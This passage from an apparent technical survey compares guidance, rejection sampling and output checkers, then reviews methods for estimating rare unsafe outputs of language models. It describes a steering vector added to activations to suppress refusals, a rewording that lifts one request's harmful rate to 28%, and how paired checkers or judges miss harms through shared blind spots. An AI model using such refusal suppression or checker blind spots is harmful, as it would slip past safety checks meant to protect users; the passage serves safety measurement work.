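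Other recent work tries to make twists faster to compute or more accurate. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) builds on Zhao and colleagues' method to find undesirable outputs and make them rarer. According to the paper, generating from a twisted language model can take two network passes per token, one for the model and one for the twist. For diffusion models with discrete states, *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) trains a network to predict the twist in one pass, because simulating $M$ endings at every step takes time proportional to $M$. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) learns twists that steer the particles before the weights correct them. With the exact $h$ as the twist,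 the weights are constant, so the particles need no correction.

### When drawing again is better

On most prompts, rejection sampling remains the better choice, even with an imperfect checker. Suppose that $\delta = 0.001$ and the checker rejects 2% of safe outputs. Rejection sampling then takes about 1.02 draws per accepted output and samples exactly from the generator's distribution restricted to what the checker accepts. Guidance trained on the same checker only approximates that distribution and takes longer. Jaiswal and Farooque report that it adds 5 to 6% to the sampling time for small photographs and 27% on Stable Diffusion. Even if every guided output passed, guidance would save sampling time only when the checker rejected more than about 6% of unguided outputs for small photographs and 21% on Stable Diffusion.

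Guidance pays when few outputs are acceptable. Jaiswal and Farooque compared the sampling time per acceptable image at three base rates, with $\gamma = 2$:

| Constraint | Unguided images that pass | Draws per accepted image | Guided images that pass | Saving in sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough red | 30.8% | 3.2 | 97.2% | 3.0 times |
| Bright upper half | 22.5% | 4.4 | 99.5% | 4.2 times |
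| Much more red | 1.7% | 59 | 95.5% to 99.0% | 53 to 55 times |

With sampling error, the last saving could be anywhere from 38 to 77 times, because the base rate of 1.7% was estimated from only 2,000 images. The comparison also leaves out the time spent training $\hat h$. Between 0.5% and 4.5% of the images from the guided samplers still fail the check, while rejection sampling returns none that fail. Checking the guided images and redrawing the failures removes them and requires at most 5% more draws, but it doesn't correct the proportions among the images that pass.

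Streaming is another reason to use guidance, which acts before each token appears. A chatbot that shows each word as it is written can't retract it, so it can't use rejection sampling. It also can't use sequential Monte Carlo over the whole answer, because the sampler may drop any particle until the end. An operator who streams therefore gives up the final check, which is the only step that compensates for a bad $\hat h$.

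Guidance can also reduce the number of slow or expensive checks, such as laboratory simulations or human reviews. Jaiswal and Farooque's method uses the checker only to label the training data, not during sampling. For Stable Diffusion, they used 30,000 labelled images. With that many labels and a base rate of 1.7%, guidance would need fewer checks than rejection sampling only after about 500 accepted outputs.

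### Adding a second checker

An operator who doesn't trust one checker can add another and accept only outputs that pass both. The combined miss rate is the first checker's miss rate times the share of its misses that the second also misses. When two checkers each miss 10% of unsafe outputs, the combined rate is 1% only if their misses are independent.

A shared blind spot is enough to break independence. Suppose that 90% of unsafe outputs are of familiar kinds, of which each checker misses 2%, and that 10% are of a new kind, of which each misses 82%. Each checker then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, together they miss

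$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 6.8\% .$$

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker rejects 5% of safe outputs, the pair rejects up to 10%. A second checker is therefore most useful when its training data and methods differ from the first one's. The operator can test whether the two checkers' misses are independent by running both on the same labelled unsafe outputs and comparing the combined miss rate with the product of the individual miss rates.

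Adding two guidance gradients also assumes independence, but between the constraints rather than the misses. Besides the two conflicting colour constraints, Jaiswal and Farooque tested a nearly independent pair, which required a molecule to pass the drug-like filter and contain a ring. Without guidance, 39.6% of molecules met both constraints, close to the 41.6% expected if the two were independent. With guidance, 78.3% met both, and the product of the separate rates was 78.6%.

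### How many samples a safety claim needs

Suppose a test of $n$ independent outputs finds none unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^n$, which falls below 5% once $r$ exceeds about $3/n$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 outputs with none unsafe. A sampler with half that rate would pass this test only 22% of the time, so a developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a much safer sampler or a larger test that allows a few unsafe outputs.

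Estimating a rate takes more samples than bounding it. To estimate a rate $r$ with a standard error of 10% of its true value, plain sampling needs about $100/r$ outputs, which is a million when $r$ is 1 in 10,000. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about $10^{11}$.

These numbers rest on the assumption that the judge detects every unsafe output. If the judge is the same classifier that filtered the outputs, with the same threshold, the measured failure rate is zero whatever the true rate. When guidance replaces the filter, the measured rate isn't exactly zero, but it still excludes every unsafe output that both the judge and the guide miss. In most of Jaiswal and Farooque's tests, using one program for both labels and scores was sound because the program defined the constraint. The same isn't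 true of a harm classifier, which can be wrong about whether an output is harmful.

A different judge helps only if it catches what the filter misses. Suppose 3 in 10,000 filtered outputs are unsafe and the new judge misses 90% of them. Among 30,000 outputs, nine are unsafe, and the judge flags about one. If it also flags 1% of harmless outputs, it raises about 300 false alarms. People can read all the flagged outputs, but the other eight unsafe outputs are among the about 29,700 that nobody reads.

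### Estimating rates too small to count

Importance sampling measures rare events with a proposal $q$ that produces them more often. It draws $n$ outputs from $q$ and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat r = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in U] .$$

The estimate is unbiased if $q$ can produce every unsafe output that $p$ can. The best proposal is the generator conditioned on harm, which is an h-transform with $1-h$ in place of $h$. Every sample from it would give the exact answer. This proposal isn't available in practice, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

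Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations that suppresses refusals. To keep the importance weights stable, they can mix the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original model's or switch back to the original after the opening tokens. The estimates match plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. The method also makes it practical to test many wordings of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 28%. Their reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm a rate as low as one in eight million.

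Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead. They train the model towards the rare event and penalise departures from the original model, adapting the penalty to how uneven the importance weights are. They tested the method on over 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. On the events easiest to verify, which only required a particular token to appear, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities below $10^{-7}$, even after counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. But the method needs a training signal that leads the model towards the event, and such a signal is harder to define for a real harm than for a token.

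The weights can show no sign of a problem even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose that harm can happen in two ways, each with probability 0.00005, and that the proposal produces the first in half of its runs but the second in only one run per million. A test of 1,000 samples then has a 99.9% chance of missing the second way. All the observed harmful outputs have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be, yet the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.1% of tests, a single output with a weight of 50 pushes the estimate to about 5%. The estimator is unbiased, but that only means its average over all tests is correct. Yang and colleagues warn about this problem and use the effective sample size only to tune their penalty, not as proof that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

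*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no separate proposal distribution. It draws every token from the original model but pauses at intervals to sort the partial texts into groups. It then copies texts in rare, promising groups and removes some from common groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but the choice of groups still affects the quality of the results. The best results came from sorting texts by the model's internal activations early in generation and by the harm score later.

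They compared the methods on a prompt for which about 1 story in 80,000 was toxic. Each method made 40 estimates, using 14,336 samples for each. The last row shows what plain sampling with the same number of samples would give in theory.

| Method | Average estimate ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Standard deviation ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Estimates equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
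| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then harm score (Liu and colleagues) | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups (Liu and colleagues) | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

Every standard deviation is larger than the rate, so a single estimate from any of these methods is unreliable at this budget. The reference value of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ is also uncertain by more than a quarter, since it corresponds to 13 toxic stories in about a million. On Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.25% of answers to requests about illegal goods were harmful, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers in five runs of 1,024 samples. The estimates were 0.57% from the steered model and 0.31% from the weighted ensemble.

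The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues reused the old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate on another prompt from 0.004% to 0.029%. Both methods with a separate proposal underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because their proposals targeted the old definition. The weighted ensemble's estimate was within about 2% of the new rate when it grouped early texts by activations.

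Splitting methods write a small probability as a product of larger ones. If 10% of samples reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth is 1 in 10,000, and each 10% is easy to estimate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo for models whose internals aren't accessible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses score levels for failures that depend on rare inputs, and notes that importance sampling over inputs often finds no example of the rarest failures and so estimates their probability as zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes local changes to a text and uses a score to decide which to keep. When Yang and colleagues tested that method on events with verified probabilities below about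 $10^{-5}$, it found none of them.

All of these methods can also measure how often a system still produces unsafe outputs after safety measures are applied. If guidance changes a language model's token probabilities in a known way, importance sampling applies directly, with the guided model as $p$. For rejection sampling, the residual unsafe rate is the probability that the unmodified generator produces an unsafe output that passes the checker, divided by the probability that its output passes at all. Importance sampling can estimate the first probability, and plain sampling can estimate the second.

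Using 500 test samples instead of 30,000 also makes it practical for people, or a slower and better judge, to label every output. The proposal still has to produce the harms that the checker misses. If its designers steer it with examples that the checker flagged, it may rarely produce those missed harms, and the estimate will usually be too low.
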